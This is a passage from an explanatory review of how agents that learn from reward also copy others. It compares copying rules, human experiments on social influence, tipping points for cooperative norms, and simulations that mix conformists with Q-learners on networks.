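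For any single choice, value shaping is a special case of the prior rule. An agent that adds η·f(a) to its values and then applies softmax chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(β·η·f(a))·exp(β·Q(a)). This is the prior rule with λ = 1/β and q(a) ∝ exp(β·η·f(a)). In the example, a bonus of 0.4 per neighbour has the same effect as a copied policy of 69% cooperation, so an experimenter who saw only one choice from each agent could not tell the two rules apart.

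### What remains when the neighbours are out of sight

The rules make different predictions if the agent keeps playing with the same neighbours but can no longer see what they do. Suppose the neighbours behave as before, so cooperating still earns 3 and defecting 3.9. The table gives the probability of cooperation after one observation, with a learning rate of 0.2.

| Rule | Neighbours in view | Out of view, after trying each action once | After trying each action five times |
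|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 47.3% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| Value shaping | 47.5% | 43.5% | 34.6% |
| Prior, copied policy stored | 47.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |

Under the mixture rule, the agent immediately returns to its own values because there is nothing left to copy. Under value shaping, the bonus is the part of an action's value that came from others, and it shrinks by a fifth each time the agent takes that action. A bonus on an action the agent avoids can therefore last indefinitely.

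The prior rule's prediction depends on what the modeller assumes about q. If the agent stores the copied policy and never revises it, its influence doesn't fade. If the agent recalculates q each round from what it can see, the influence vanishes as quickly as under the mixture rule.

Copying can also have lasting effects under the mixture rule, but only by changing what the agent experiences. An agent that copies its neighbours tries actions it would otherwise have avoided, then updates its values as usual from the rewards it receives. The agent in the example already has accurate values for both actions, so it learns nothing new by copying.

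### Does copying outlast the observation in people?

Najar and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the lasting influence of another player's choices from the momentary influence. Participants repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols, each of which won or lost them a point. The better symbol won 70% of the time in the first experiment, which had 24 participants, and 60% of the time in the second, which had 44. On some trials, participants saw which symbol another player chose but not whether it won. They believed this player was the person who had come to the laboratory with them, but a computer generated the choices. It picked the better symbol 80% of the time when simulating a skilled player and 20% of the time when simulating an unskilled one.

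Earlier experiments had followed each observation with exactly one private choice, so they could not show whether the influence carried over to a second. Najar and colleagues varied the number of observations and private choices that came in a row. They then compared four models of the participants' choices:

- a baseline in which people learned only from their own points
- decision biasing, in which an observation shifts the next choice but leaves stored values alone
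- value shaping
- model-based imitation, in which the learner works out what the demonstrator seems to value and leans towards it

The basic form of decision biasing moves the probability of choosing the demonstrated option a fraction αᵢ of the way towards 1. This is the mixture rule with one person to copy and σ equal to αᵢ. Najar and colleagues also tested an improved form, in which consecutive observations add up in a temporary memory.

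When the demonstrator was skilled, value shaping best described about 90% of participants in the first experiment and nearly all in the second. Both forms of decision biasing predicted that people would match the demonstrator less on their second private choice than on their first, but participants' choices did not fit this prediction. Value shaping's predictions came closest to what they chose. Value shaping also fit best, though by a smaller margin, in a reanalysis of an earlier experiment with 302 people, in which the odds of winning drifted over time and the demonstrators' choices came from real players. It best described an estimated 53% of those participants, compared with the 25% expected from an even split among the four models.

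The evidence for persistence covers a short period, since it comes from comparing the first and second choices after an observation. Participants also had to select the demonstrator's symbol themselves before they could continue, and making that selection may have a stronger effect on later choices than only watching it.

Participants gave more weight to their own results than to the demonstrator's choices, even when the demonstrator chose better than they did. They mostly ignored unskilled demonstrators, although they never saw whether those demonstrators won. Najar and colleagues explain this with a model in which the learner judges demonstrators by whether they agree with it. αᵢ moves towards 1 when the demonstrator picks the option the learner currently values most, and towards 0 otherwise. This model fit participants' choices better than value shaping with a fixed αᵢ. In the 302-person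 experiment, where the gap in skill was smaller, participants copied the better demonstrator more than the worse one only if they had seen the demonstrators' scores on an intelligence test.

Judging others by agreement works well when everyone is looking for the same best option. In a social dilemma, it would weaken cooperative norms, because an agent that had learned that defection brings higher rewards would count every cooperating neighbour as a poor judge and gradually stop copying them.

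### A different answer in larger groups

Toyokawa and Gaissmaier reached the opposite conclusion about where copying acts. In their online experiment, 185 people played alone and 400 played in groups of two to eight, for 70 rounds. In one task, a safe option paid about 150 points, while a risky one paid 50 with probability 0.7 and 550 with probability 0.3, an average of 200. Two other tasks had four options, and in a fourth task the risky option paid less on average than the safe one. Group members could see how many people had chosen each option in the previous round, but not what they had earned.

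The mixture rule described people in groups better than either value shaping or learning from rewards alone. Across the four tasks, the average copying weight σ was between 0.08 and 0.12, and the average conformity exponent θ was between 1.4 and 1.8. Averages of θ above 1 suggest conformist copying, but in three of the tasks the 95% interval for θ extended below 1, so people may instead have copied each option in proportion to how many others chose it. With σ at 0.1 and θ at 1.6, the agent in the example would cooperate 34.5% of the time, compared with 28.9% without copying.

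The experiment also shows how momentary copying can have a lasting effect on what people learn. Someone who tries the risky option and gets 50 points will value it less and tend to avoid it, so they miss the large payoffs that would have corrected their estimate. Researchers call this the hot stove effect. Copying counteracts it even when most people choose the safe option. If someone would choose the risky option 5% of the time based on their own values, and a quarter of the others choose it, then with σ at 0.3 and θ at 1 their chance of choosing it rises to 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 11%. They will therefore try it more than twice as often, and may learn from experience that it is worth choosing.

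People with a higher copying weight took more risks in all four tasks, including the one in which the risky option was worse. In that task, copying led people away from the better choice.

One likely reason the two experiments favoured different rules is that group members in Toyokawa and Gaissmaier's experiment saw fresh social information in every round after the first, so they had no private stretches in which a lasting bonus would have been easiest to detect. But the researchers' method identified the correct model in tests on simulated data, so the difference may be real. People may respond differently to a changing count of several others' choices than to a single player whose choices they have to repeat. Both rules may also be slightly wrong. Wu and Toyokawa point to a third model, in which people treat others' choices as imperfect evidence because tastes differ, and report that it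 describes people better than either rule.

### Is agreement rewarding in itself?

If seeing an action works like a reward, agreeing with others might feel good. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) describes studies in which people rated faces or pieces of music and then learned whether others agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, as food or money does. Mauter and Liljeholm (2026), in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, object that the ventral striatum, where much of this evidence was found, also responds to novelty, unpleasant events and the imitation of simple movements. They propose a behavioural test based on the idea that a real reward should make people like whatever else was present when they received it.

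Their two studies had 359 participants, who played online in groups of three. In each round, all three players chose between the same two abstract shapes, then saw one another's choices and each shape's payoff, with the lower payoff cut to zero. Both shapes' payoffs came from the same distribution, so other players' choices gave no information about which shape was better. After each round, both shapes took on a background colour. For example, one colour always appeared after the participant won with a shape all three players had chosen, and another always appeared after the participant won with a shape no one else had chosen.

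In the first study, people who had just lost were more likely to choose the same shape again if both other players had also chosen it than if neither had (95% interval for the difference: 1 to 15 percentage points). But people didn't prefer colours that had followed agreement to colours that had followed dissent in either study, and agreement didn't make them rate a colour as more pleasant. In the first study, colours that had followed wins did gain in pleasantness compared with those that had followed losses.

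A model of imitation without social reward fitted the choices better than a model in which agreement counted as extra money. Adding social reward to the imitation model did not improve it. Part of the imitation model's advantage may come from allowing copying to change values at a different speed from money, while the social-reward model uses one learning rate for both.

The colour test could also have missed a weak social reward. In the second study, people preferred colours that had followed a win to those that had followed a loss only when they had been alone in their choice, so even money did not always make a colour attractive. Half of the participants in that study played for charity, which the researchers thought might make agreement more rewarding, but these participants did not prefer the agreement colours either.

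Mauter and Liljeholm's result seems to contradict the finding that others' actions work as a pseudo-reward. The two are compatible, because they concern different things. Najar and colleagues found that social information changes the value of the observed option and lasts into later choices. They did not test whether it spreads to anything else, and they note that their task can't distinguish an extra reward from a direct change to an option's value. Mauter and Liljeholm found no sign of spreading, but their imitation model also stores social information. In simplified notation, the update is

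V(s) ← V(s) + α·[m − V_m(s)] + α_c·[c − V_c(s)]

where V(s) is the value of shape s, m is the money it paid and c is the number of other players who chose the same shape. V_m and V_c are the parts of the value that come from money and from copying, and α and α_c are their learning rates. The copying term therefore enters the same stored value that guides the next choice. People may store what others chose in the value of that particular option without experiencing agreement as a general reward.

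This distinction matters for norms because, if agreement were a general reward, people might seek it in new situations and accept a loss to get it. If copying only raises the value of particular actions, its influence should be limited to those actions and fade as people learn what the actions earn.

None of these experiments involved a social dilemma, because participants' choices never affected one another's payoffs. Mauter and Liljeholm's studies came closest to a conflict. People sometimes stayed with a shape that had just lost, but its expected payoff was no lower than the alternative's. In a social dilemma, an agent that copies cooperators gives up some payoff every time, and its neighbours' cooperation also raises its own payoff. The copying weight of about 0.1 was estimated from people looking for a good option, and could be higher or lower when following others means giving up a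 known gain.

### Other ways a norm can enter a decision

Norms can affect an agent that learns from reward in ways other than copying. *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance* (Morris and Cushman, 2018) places competing explanations of why people obey norms within reinforcement learning, and compares them by which part of a decision the norm is thought to change. In that framework, a decision depends on a reward function, which gives the payoff of an action, and a transition function, which gives the situation that follows it. People can also act out of habit, repeating actions that earned rewards in the past.

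A norm could change the reward function if people feel guilty about breaking it. If guilt is worth −1 to the agent in the example, the value of defection falls from 3.9 to 2.9 and cooperation becomes the better action. This requires no copying and would still work when the agent can't see its neighbours.

A norm could also change the transition function if breaking it makes neighbours less cooperative in the next round. Like the pairs that learned win-stay, lose-shift, patient agents would then cooperate out of self-interest, but only while their neighbours could respond.

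Habit would make an agent slower to abandon a norm. If it learned to cooperate while its neighbours punished defectors, it would store a low value for defecting. It would keep that value after the punishment stopped, until it tried defecting again and received a higher reward than before.

All three can produce the same cooperation as copying, so a high cooperation rate isn't enough to identify the cause. Morris and Cushman also point out that many experiments test whether factors such as time pressure make people more cooperative, but don't vary whether a norm of cooperation is present. If time pressure raised cooperation just as much without such a norm, it would be making people more generous rather than more likely to follow the norm.

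## When does such an agent break with the majority, and where does the group end up?

The donation game gives the simplest answers, because the gain from defecting, g, doesn't depend on what the others do.

The thresholds and tipping points here are illustrative calculations from the three rules, not published findings. They assume that agents already know what each action earns and, in those that use softmax, that β is 1.

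### How large a gain it takes

Under the mixture rule, an agent that sees only cooperators defects at most 1 − σ of the time, however large the gain g is. When σ is 0.4, defection is more likely than cooperation only if the agent's own values would lead it to defect with a probability above 0.5/0.6, or about 83%, which requires g above 1.61. When σ is 0.5 or more, no gain can make defection more likely than cooperation. If only a share x of the neighbours cooperate and the agent copies each action in proportion to how often it sees it, the same is true once σ·x reaches 0.5.

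Under value shaping, each action receives a bonus in proportion to the share of neighbours who chose it. Let w be the bonus for an action that all of them chose. Defection wins when

g > w·(share cooperating − share defecting)

With four neighbours and a bonus of 0.4 for each, w is 1.6. If three of the four cooperate, the threshold is 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so an agent with a gain of 0.9 defects slightly more often than it cooperates. This threshold applies after a single observation, before stored bonuses build up.

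Under the prior rule, defection becomes the likelier choice when

g > λ·ln(q_C/q_D)

where q_C and q_D are the probabilities of cooperating and defecting under the copied policy. With λ at 0.5, the threshold is 1.10 if the copied policy cooperates 90% of the time and 2.30 if it cooperates 99% of the time. If q_D is zero, the agent never defects.

The table shows the gain above which defection is the likelier choice.

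| Neighbours cooperating | Mixture, σ = 0.4 | Mixture, σ = 0.6 | Value shaping, w = 1.6 | Prior, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.69 | 1.95 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 1.19 | no gain is enough | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| 99% | 1.56 | no gain is enough | 1.57 | 2.30 |
| 100% | 1.61 | no gain is enough | 1.60 | no gain is enough |

Under the prior rule, one defector in a hundred makes defection possible for an agent that would otherwise never defect. The same proportion barely changes the threshold under value shaping or under the mixture rule with σ at 0.4.

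An experimenter could use the bottom row to tell the rules apart by raising the gain while every visible neighbour cooperates. The defection rate would approach 100% under value shaping, level off at 1 − σ under the mixture rule and stay at zero under the prior rule. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier estimated a copying weight (σ) of about 0.1 for people, though not from a social dilemma. A weight that low would do little to prevent defection, because a gain of 0.22 is enough to make defection the more likely choice even when everyone else cooperates.

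### Proportional copying only delays the change

When everyone in a group uses the same rule, each agent's defection also changes what the others see. Suppose that all agents choose at the same time, each sees a representative sample of the group, and their own values alone would lead them to cooperate 10% of the time. With β at 1, this corresponds to a gain of 2.2. If a share x of the group cooperates in one round and agents copy in proportion (θ = 1), the share in the next round under the mixture rule is

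x′ = (1 − σ)·0.1 + σ·x

For every σ below 1, the share stops changing only when x is 10%. Copying affects only how fast the group gets there, because each round leaves a fraction σ of the remaining distance. From a start of 90% cooperation, the group comes within one percentage point of its final level after 5 rounds if σ is 0.4 and after 20 rounds if σ is 0.8. An observer who watched the slower group for only two or three rounds could mistake its slow decline for a stable norm.

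Under the prior rule, proportional copying leads to an even lower level of cooperation. The calculation is easiest in log-odds, L = ln[x/(1 − x)], which is zero when half the group cooperates and positive when more than half do. If agents take the group's last round as their copied policy, then

L′ = L − g/λ

With g at 0.3 and λ at 0.5, L falls by 0.6 each round. A group that starts at 90% cooperation is at 45% after four rounds and 2% after ten. The group's behaviour already reflects the gain from defecting, and agents apply that gain again each round, so any positive gain eventually drives cooperation towards zero. Under the mixture rule, agents' own values enter each choice afresh and keep cooperation at 10%.

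Game theorists have shown more generally that a strictly dominated action always dies out under standard payoff-based copying, in which an agent considers one randomly chosen member of the population at a time. An action is strictly dominated if some other action earns more whatever the rest of the population does. In the donation game, for example, defection strictly dominates cooperation. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) reviews this result and then shows its limits.

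Providing a larger benefit doesn't help cooperators either. Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026) point out in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* that when everyone interacts equally with everyone else, all agents receive the same benefits from others. These benefits cancel out when agents compare payoffs, leaving only the cost of cooperating.

Proportional copying can change the final outcome only where agents still have something to learn. In Toyokawa and Gaissmaier's population model of safe and risky choices, more proportional copying (θ = 1) counteracted the hot stove effect and raised the number of people who ended up choosing the risky option.

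### Conformist copying creates a tipping point

With a conformity exponent above 1, agents exaggerate whatever majority they see. If θ is 3, the mixture rule gives

x′ = (1 − σ)·0.1 + σ·x³/[x³ + (1 − x)³]

With σ at 0.8, a group settles near 81% cooperation if it starts above about 56% and near 2% if it starts below, even with identical agents and payoffs. The lower level is well below the 10% cooperation that agents would choose if they ignored one another, because conformity suppresses cooperation when defectors are the majority.

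| σ | Low state | Tipping point | High state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 52% | 91% |
| 0.8 | 2% | 56% | 81% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 59% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 3% | none | none |

As σ falls and agents rely more on their own values, the high state and the tipping point move towards each other. They meet at about 66% cooperation when σ is about 0.72, and at lower σ only the low state exists. Cooperation therefore declines from 81% to about two-thirds, then drops abruptly to 3%.

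Restoring the old conditions may not bring cooperation back. Suppose σ drops from 0.8 to 0.7 in a group at 81% cooperation. After eight rounds, 59% still cooperate, and raising σ back to 0.8 would return the group to 81%. One round later, 55% cooperate, which is just below the tipping point, and cooperation would fall to 2% even if σ returned to 0.8. Two groups of identical agents can therefore behave very differently because σ dropped temporarily in one of them long ago.

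The gain from defecting, g, has little influence on the high state when σ is large. Even if g were so large that agents' own values never led them to cooperate, the high state would survive as long as σ was above 0.75. With σ at 0.8, it would fall only from 81% to 78%. The effect is small because a single agent's defection is limited to 1 − σ. This is a reason to doubt that the mixture rule describes behaviour under very large temptations.

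The mixture model can have a tipping point only if σ·θ is above 1, because the curve for conformist copying has a slope of at most θ, and the group can have more than one stable state only if a change in what agents see produces a larger change in what they do. The average estimates for people, σ of about 0.1 and θ of about 1.6, give a product of 0.16. A group with these values would settle at about 9% cooperation from any start. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier's own population model gave a similar result, with two stable states only when θ was 2 or more and σ was large.

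### Tipping points under the other two rules

If agents under the prior rule copy with a conformity exponent θ, the log-odds of the copied policy are θ times those of the group, so

L′ = θ·L − g/λ

When θ is above 1, the tipping point is at L = g/[λ·(θ − 1)]. For example, if θ = 1.5, g = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, the tipping point is at L = 1.2, or about 77% cooperation. A group that starts above it moves to full cooperation, and a group that starts below it moves to full defection. The change is slow near the tipping point and then accelerates. In this example, a group that starts at 75% cooperation is still at 61% after five rounds but below 1% after ten.

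A larger gain raises the tipping point, but never to 100%. The tipping point is 97% when g is 0.9 and 99% when g is 1.15. In theory, a norm that everyone follows can therefore survive any gain. But if agents choose at random in 2% of rounds, about 1% of them are defecting at any time, and a gain above 1.15 is then enough to make the norm collapse.

Value shaping leads to an equation that economists already know. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, studied people who choose between two options by a softmax-like rule and have a desire to conform. They showed that several equilibria exist once social influence exceeds a threshold. *Integrating economic and psychological insights in binary choice models with social interactions* gives the condition for an equilibrium as

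m = tanh(βh + βJm)

Here m is the share choosing one option minus the share choosing the other, h is the private advantage of the first option, and J is the strength of social influence. If agents add the bonus to their learned values each round without storing it, value shaping in the donation game has the same form, with h = −g/2 and J = w/2. Two stable states are possible only if β·w is above 2.

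The bonus of 1.6 in the earlier example is too weak to create a tipping point when β is 1. With w at 4 and g at 0.9, the group settles near 1% or 92% cooperation, with a tipping point at about 75%. The cooperative state disappears once g rises above 1.07. So under value shaping, unlike under the other two rules, a large enough temptation always destroys the norm, even without exploration.

### Similar results in published models

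Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that copying that favours common actions can preserve a dominated action. In one of their examples, an agent meets several others and decides whether to adopt the action that most of them take. They apply rules of this type to a game in which one action gives a payoff of 1 and the other gives slightly less, whatever anyone does. If the worse action starts above half the population by any fixed margin, it takes over completely when the payoff difference is small enough. The prior rule behaves the same way because its tipping point approaches 50% as g approaches zero.

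Their proof requires that agents sometimes switch to an action that pays less. If agents only adopt actions that earn more than their own, defectors in a two-action game like this one never return to cooperation, so cooperation dies out however strong the agents' bias towards common behaviour is.

Mertikopoulos and Viossat also show that a dominated action can survive if copying favours rare actions. Suppose agents look for someone whose action differs from their own, try once more if they don't find one, and then adopt the other action with a probability proportional to its payoff. An action that earns two-thirds as much as its rival then keeps a 20% share, and one that earns 80% as much keeps a third. The population reaches these shares from any starting mix of the two actions, so there is no tipping point.

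Two earlier models differ on how much conformity a cooperative norm needs. *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) models a mixture of payoff-based and conformist copying, in which cooperation has a fixed cost. Without punishment, cooperation lasts only if conformity makes up more than half of the mixture, which Henrich and Boyd thought very unlikely because useful new practices would then never spread. *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks* (Peña, Volken and colleagues, 2009) uses nearly the same equation for a well-mixed group, but its formula gives a threshold of only 20% conformity in a donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1.

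The two models disagree because they scale payoffs differently. Henrich and Boyd divide the difference in payoff by its largest possible value. When the cost is fixed, the difference is always at its largest, so a trivial cost counts as much as a ruinous one and the required share of conformity is always one half. Peña and colleagues divide by the gap between the best and worst payoffs in the game, so the required share depends on the cost. If the cost falls from 1 to 0.1, the share falls from 20% to about 3%. Henrich and Boyd's figure is therefore weak evidence that conformity can't sustain cooperation when its cost is low. In both models, however, cooperators who start in the minority die out.

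Agents that learn only from reward can have tipping points too, but not in the donation game. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, analysed a smooth form of Q-learning in which agents learn one value for each action, regardless of the situation. They showed that a tiny change in the amount of exploration can make an equilibrium vanish, and that the outcome depends on the whole history of exploration, not only its final level. A period of exploration leaves agents far better off in some games and far worse off in others. These jumps require a game with several equilibria. In the donation game, the difference in reward is always g, so such learners have only one resting point and any tipping point must come from copying.

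Guo (2023), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games*, examined games that reward agents for matching their neighbours. If agents choose very noisily or forget quickly, they all come to favour the safer option, even if everyone initially favoured the one with the highest payoff when all choose it. If they choose accurately or have long memories, the outcome can depend on which option they initially favoured. The donation game doesn't reward matching, so the pressure to match has to come from conformist copying instead.

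### A model fitted to people

Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues (2016), in *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior*, built a model that is closely related to the prior rule and fitted it to two large experiments. An agent's log-odds of cooperating change according to

L′ = (1 − α)·L + β·ΔU

where α is now the rate at which the agent forgets, and ΔU is the motivation to cooperate that the last round produced. The agent's starting point is its own past behaviour, and the norm enters through ΔU, which adds a payoff term to a norm term with weight h. The norm term rises if the agent itself cooperated, rises with the share of neighbours who cooperated, and rises further if both did.

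Depending on the parameters, cooperation in the model has one stable level, two stable levels with a tipping point between them, or no stable level, so that it fluctuates indefinitely. This endless fluctuation arises from the extra effect when the agent and its neighbours both cooperated.

In the experiments, 625 people on a grid and 604 on an irregular network played the weak prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours for 52 rounds. Mutual cooperation paid 7 and defecting against a cooperator paid 10. Cooperation fell from about 60% to about 35% on both networks, and the fitted model reproduced this decline. With the fitted parameters, the model has one stable level of cooperation, but the parameters were within 3% and 11% of a critical point, where a small change in conditions would cause a large change in cooperation.

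Realpe-Gómez and colleagues assumed a single stable level when they estimated the parameters, so finding only one is partly a result of that assumption. They call the evidence of a nearby critical point preliminary, and the experiments did not test for it directly by varying the payoffs. They also note that participants could have inferred their neighbours' behaviour from their own payoffs, so reward learning without any norm might produce similar choices.

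### How the assumptions affect the answers

The calculations assume that the group is well mixed, that g is fixed, that all agents are identical and that the group is large enough for chance to average out.

In a network, clusters can protect cooperators who would die out in a well-mixed group. Like Manfredi and colleagues, Peña and colleagues found that conformity increased cooperation on a ring where each agent had four neighbours. In *Conformity-Driven Agents Support Ordered Phases in the Spatial Public Goods Game* (2016), the same conditions could lead to either full cooperation or full defection only when the share of conformity-driven agents was high. If agents can strengthen ties with cooperators and weaken ties with defectors, defectors also lose future benefits. In Russell and colleagues' simulations of such a network, cooperation was much higher than in a well-mixed group once the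 benefit exceeded about three times the cost.

If the gain from defecting falls as cooperation declines, as in the weak prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can survive with a smaller majority. Suppose the gain under the prior rule is 0.3 when everyone cooperates and shrinks in proportion to the share of cooperators. With θ at 1.5 and λ at 0.5, the tipping point falls from 77% to about 70%. It can't fall to 50%, because at that point conformity favours neither side and defecting still brings a gain.

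Differences between agents can remove the tipping point altogether. *Discrete Choices under Social Influence* (Gordon, Nadal and colleagues, 2007) models people whose private preferences differ and who are all drawn towards the more popular choice. Two stable outcomes are possible only when social influence is strong relative to the spread of preferences. With a wide spread, some people switch at every level of popularity, so the group changes gradually. The mixture rule is an exception because it averages agents' own choices with copied ones. If agents have the same σ and θ, only their average tendency to cooperate independently affects the group, so variation around that average does not move the tipping point.

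In a small group, chance would end a cooperative norm far more easily than it would restore one. With σ at 0.8 and θ at 3, the cooperation rate in a group of 20 in the high state would vary by about 9 percentage points from round to round, and it would fall below the tipping point in just under 1% of rounds. To leave the low state, 12 of the 20 would have to cooperate at once, when each has only a 2% chance of doing so.

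## What happens when copiers and reward learners share a population?

Each agent in those calculations both copied others and learned from rewards. A population can instead mix agents that only copy with agents that learn only from their own rewards. Fan and colleagues simulated such populations in a prisoner's dilemma with punishment. They spread conformists and Q-learners evenly over a square grid, where each agent plays its four neighbours, and varied the conformist share φ from 0 to 1.

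Conformists see what their neighbours do but ignore payoffs, whereas Q-learners learn about their neighbours only through their own payoffs. A conformist almost always changes its action if only one neighbour shares it, half the time if two do, and almost never if three or four do. Q-learners revise their estimates quickly, with a learning rate of 0.8.

The table shows what an agent earns from one neighbour.

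| Agent's action | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects | Neighbour punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Defect | b | 0 | b − 0.5 |
| Punish | 1 | −0.1 | 1 |

A punisher behaves like a cooperator but also pays 0.1 to fine each defecting neighbour 0.5. Fan and colleagues therefore count punishers as cooperative when reporting overall cooperation, but their conformists treat cooperating and punishing as separate actions. If two neighbours defect, one cooperates and one punishes, defection is the most common action even though half the neighbours count as cooperative.

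With a fine of 0.5, defecting against a punisher earns less than cooperating only if b is below 1.5. Plain cooperators impose no fine, so the deterrent is weaker when only some neighbours punish. At b = 1.3, an agent with four cooperative neighbours earns 4 by cooperating and 5.2 minus 0.5 per punisher by defecting, so cooperating earns more only if at least three of the four punish. At b = 1.6, defecting earns more even if all four punish, because it still yields 4.4.

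### The best and worst mixtures

Overall cooperation was highest when about 40% of the agents were conformists and lowest when about 80% were. The share of conformists also changed the level of temptation at which defectors began to outnumber plain cooperators.

| Conformist share φ | Defectors overtake cooperators at |
|---|---|
| 0 | b ≈ 1.2 |
| 0.4 | b ≈ 1.6 |
| 0.8 | b ≈ 1.3 |

By this measure, a population with 80% conformists resists temptation slightly better than one without any. But it cooperates less overall when b is small, because it has fewer punishers, which the crossover point does not include.

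With 40% conformists, cooperators stay ahead even at values of b slightly above 1.5, where defection is profitable despite the fine. This is partly because conformists keep cooperating as long as cooperation is the most common action around them, so a higher b affects them only if it first changes what their neighbours do.

A population made up entirely of conformists scored about 60% on cooperation. Conformists have no preference among the three actions, and two of the three count as cooperative, so an unbiased population would score about two-thirds. With only cooperation and defection available, the same rule gives an average of 50%. Cooperation therefore rises between φ = 0.8 and φ = 1 because the last Q-learners, which draw the population towards defection, disappear, and not because conformists favour cooperation.

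### How Q-learners lead and conformists follow

Fan and colleagues tracked populations over time and found that the mix of actions always changed first among the Q-learners and then among the conformists. They call the Q-learners leaders and the conformists followers and maintainers. The order follows partly from the rules, since a conformist that agrees with its neighbours almost never changes until one of them does.

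In populations of only Q-learners, punishers nearly died out early on, while cooperators and defectors each made up about half the population. Defectors then spread because they earned more. Some cooperators switched to punishing, which stopped the spread but left defectors in the majority. In populations with 40% conformists, punishment reversed the spread of defectors among both conformists and Q-learners.

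The difference comes from clusters, which form because neighbouring conformists settle on the same action. The average cluster centred on a conformist was about a thousand times larger than one centred on a Q-learner. In a cooperative cluster, conformists occupy the middle, where temptation has no effect on them, and Q-learners occupy the edge. Some of these Q-learners fine the defectors they meet. The fines reduce the defectors' earnings, so Q-learners among the defectors start to cooperate. Cooperation then becomes the most common action around some nearby conformists, who switch as well, and the cluster grows.

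Conformity also protects clusters of defectors, so adding more conformists eventually stops helping cooperation. At b = 1.3, defectors were least likely to defect again when φ was about 0.4. Cooperators became more likely to keep cooperating until φ reached about 0.6, but above 0.4 defectors also became more likely to keep defecting, which outweighed this gain.

Conformists are also easy for a Q-learner to exploit. Suppose a Q-learner has four conformist neighbours, all cooperating, and each of them has three other cooperating neighbours. If the Q-learner defects, cooperation is still the most common action among each conformist's neighbours, so all four will almost certainly keep cooperating. At b = 1.3, the Q-learner can keep earning 5.2 a round instead of 4. If the four neighbours were punishers, defecting would earn it only 3.2. When agents are placed at random, 41% of Q-learners have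 only conformists as neighbours at φ = 0.8, compared with 3% at φ = 0.4.

Fan and colleagues attribute the low cooperation at φ = 0.8 to punishers forming their own clusters, where they rarely meet defectors. But they describe punishers as less common at this share in one passage and more numerous in another, so it is unclear whether punishment fails because there are too few punishers or because they are clustered away from defectors.

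Larger fines raised cooperation and higher costs of punishing lowered it, both much more consistently at φ = 0.4 than at 0.8. This fits the idea that the best mixture makes punishment more effective. But punishment was available in every simulation, so the results don't show whether 40% would still be the best share without it. Fan and colleagues note that *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024) found that punishment also matters in populations of Q-learners with no conformists, where cooperation changed both gradually and abruptly as the fine, its cost and the game's payoffs varied.

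Fan and colleagues suggest that their model could describe groups of people and machines, with conformists representing people. The experiments described earlier give little support for treating people as conformists, because participants relied more on their own results than on others' choices.

### Payoff-based copiers in place of Q-learners

*Conformity enhances network reciprocity in evolutionary social dilemmas* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) combined the same kind of conformist with payoff-based copiers, without punishment. On the grid, payoff-based copiers alone reached at most 64% cooperation, and cooperation died out when b was above 1.037. With enough conformists, cooperators dominated up to a b of about 1.5. In one example, with 81% conformists and b = 1.45, cooperators took over almost the entire grid. Fan and colleagues' populations, however, cooperated least at nearly the same share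 of conformists.

The likely reason is what the other agents do at the border between cooperators and defectors. A payoff-based copier can see that a cooperator inside a cluster is doing well. Szolnoki and Perc consider a slightly uneven border where payoff-based copiers are rare. A defector there with two cooperating neighbours earns 2b and may copy a cooperator who earns 3. A cooperator who earns 2 may copy a defector who earns 2b. The first change is more likely than the second if

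3 − 2b > 2b − 2

or b < 1.25. In this range, payoff-based copiers push the border outwards and conformists keep it smooth, which gives defectors fewer places to invade. The estimate counts only the commonest changes, and cooperation survived well above 1.25 in the simulations.

A Q-learner can't observe a successful cooperator, so it never makes this comparison. Without punishers, a Q-learner with cooperative neighbours earns b times as much by defecting as by cooperating. If those neighbours don't respond to its defection, only a fine can make cooperation worthwhile.

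The benefit of conformists in Szolnoki and Perc's model depends on local interaction. In a well-mixed population, everyone ends up defecting if fewer than half of the agents are conformists. If more than half are, the payoff-based copiers still defect, and the conformists all cooperate or all defect with equal probability. A population with 80% conformists therefore averages 40% cooperation.

### Who the followers are matters on uneven networks

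Fan and colleagues found almost the same results on a small-world network, where every agent still had four neighbours but some links led further away. On a scale-free network, the share of conformists had a weaker effect. When most agents were conformists, the outcome depended heavily on the starting mix of actions and varied irregularly from one setting to the next.

Each result averages only ten runs, too few to smooth out this variation. If every run ended with the whole population on one of the three actions, chosen at random, a ten-run average would typically be off by about 15 percentage points. Small differences between mixtures with many conformists on this network are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

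Szolnoki and Perc found that conformists made little difference to cooperation on scale-free networks, or slightly reduced it, when agents compared their total payoffs. A conformist hub that defects is almost impossible to convert, because it follows the majority of its neighbours and its many followers also defect. When Szolnoki and Perc divided each agent's payoff by its number of neighbours, conformists helped cooperation much as they did on the grid.

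Dividing payoffs in this way would not change what Fan and colleagues' Q-learners choose. Each agent compares only its own actions, and scaling all its payoffs by the same factor does not change which action ranks highest. The weaker effect on their scale-free network must therefore have another cause, such as conformist hubs.

Which agents conform can matter as much as how many do. Szolnoki and Perc (2016), in *Leaders should not be conformists in evolutionary social dilemmas*, assigned conformity either at random, mostly to hubs, or mostly to agents with few neighbours. The remaining agents copied successful neighbours. Cooperation was highest when agents with few neighbours conformed and lowest when hubs did. The same pattern appeared on a random network and on networks where everyone had the same number of neighbours but some agents were more likely to be copied.

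This is stronger evidence for a leader-follower pattern than the order of changes in Fan and colleagues' simulations, because Szolnoki and Perc changed who led and observed the effect. But their leaders copied successful neighbours, and Q-learners in the same position might lead differently.

### Copiers who pass defection back

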